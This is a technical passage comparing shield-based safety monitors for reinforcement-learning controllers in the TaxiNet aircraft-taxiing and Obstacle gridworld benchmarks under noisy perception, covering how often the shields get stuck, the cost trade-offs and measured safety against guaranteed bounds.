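### The support-based shield in its original setting

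Carr and colleagues tested their shield on agents that were still learning. Without the shield, agents made unsafe choices during training, even if they received the list of possible states as an extra input, and were sometimes still unsafe afterward. With the shield, agents stayed safe and could learn much faster because they wasted no time on unsafe actions. They kept their better performance when the shield was gradually switched off after training.

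In the 2026 comparison, the same type of shield got stuck in 99% of Obstacle runs. A likely reason is the added noise. The original Obstacle has only three percepts, which are always correct: one for dead zones, one for the target and one for everything else. Seeing an ordinary cell therefore rules out being in a dead zone. Once percepts can be wrong, they rule out fewer states, and the list of possible states soon includes some that need conflicting actions.

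An agent trained with a shield can adapt to it, but the 2026 controllers had no shield until the test. The original shield also had to keep a route to the target open, which prevents dead ends. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield designed only to avoid failure may block every action.

### What getting stuck means on the ground and in the air

Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck system could take another reading, go straight, stop or alert a human. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, although it may block other traffic. Another reading would probably not help if glare persists.

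If stopping carried no penalty, the best plan would be never to leave the stand. Suppose the penalty for getting stuck or not starting is a fraction $c$ of the penalty for a failure. With the TaxiNet results under random perception, the average penalty is $0.255 + 0.215c$ for the envelope shield at $\beta = 0.9$, $0.36 + 0.01c$ for the single-belief shield at the same threshold, and $c$ for staying put. The envelope shield has the lowest penalty only if $c$ is between about 0.32 and 0.51. Below this range it is better not to taxi, and above it the single-belief shield is better. Actual failure rates would be different, but a strict shield is worth using only if the mission is too valuable to cancel and stopping is still much better than failing.

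An aircraft in flight has to continue even when a run gets stuck, and keeping its course is itself an action that the shield may have blocked. In this case, $c$ is the probability that a stuck run goes on to fail. The envelope shield has fewer failures than the single-belief shield only if $c$ is below 0.51.

A flight system would need a fallback rule, such as taking the action with the highest worst-case score. The shield's guarantee does not cover an action chosen this way. If $\beta$ is 0.95 and the best available action scores 0.6 at one of 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls from 36% to 23%.

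### Measured safety and the guaranteed bound

The guarantee for the envelope shield treats a stuck run as safe, so the fair comparison is with the share of runs that did not fail:

| System | $\beta$ | Guaranteed | Measured, random perception | Measured, worst-case perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 65% |
| | 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% |
| | 0.95 | 35.8% | 66% | 73% |
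| Obstacle | 0.85 | 1.7% | 88% | 82% |
| | 0.90 | 7.2% | 88% | 90% |
| | 0.95 | 27.7% | 94% | 92% |

The measured values are far above the bound, partly because small per-step differences compound over many steps. Avoiding failure in 66% of 20-step runs corresponds to a probability of about 97.9% per step, while the guarantee assumes only 95%. The bound also does not reliably predict which threshold works best. On TaxiNet, raising $\beta$ from 0.90 to 0.95 almost tripled the guaranteed probability, but failures under random perception rose from 25.5% to 34%. Some of this rise may be due to chance.

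Scarbro and Mangal attribute the remaining TaxiNet failures mainly to perception, since a shield cannot recover information that the percepts never contained. Raising the threshold would not solve this. At $\beta = 0.95$, the envelope shield got stuck in 26.5% of runs under random perception, and a 99% guarantee over 20 steps requires a far higher threshold. With TaxiNet's error rates, a shield that strict would probably get stuck in nearly every run.
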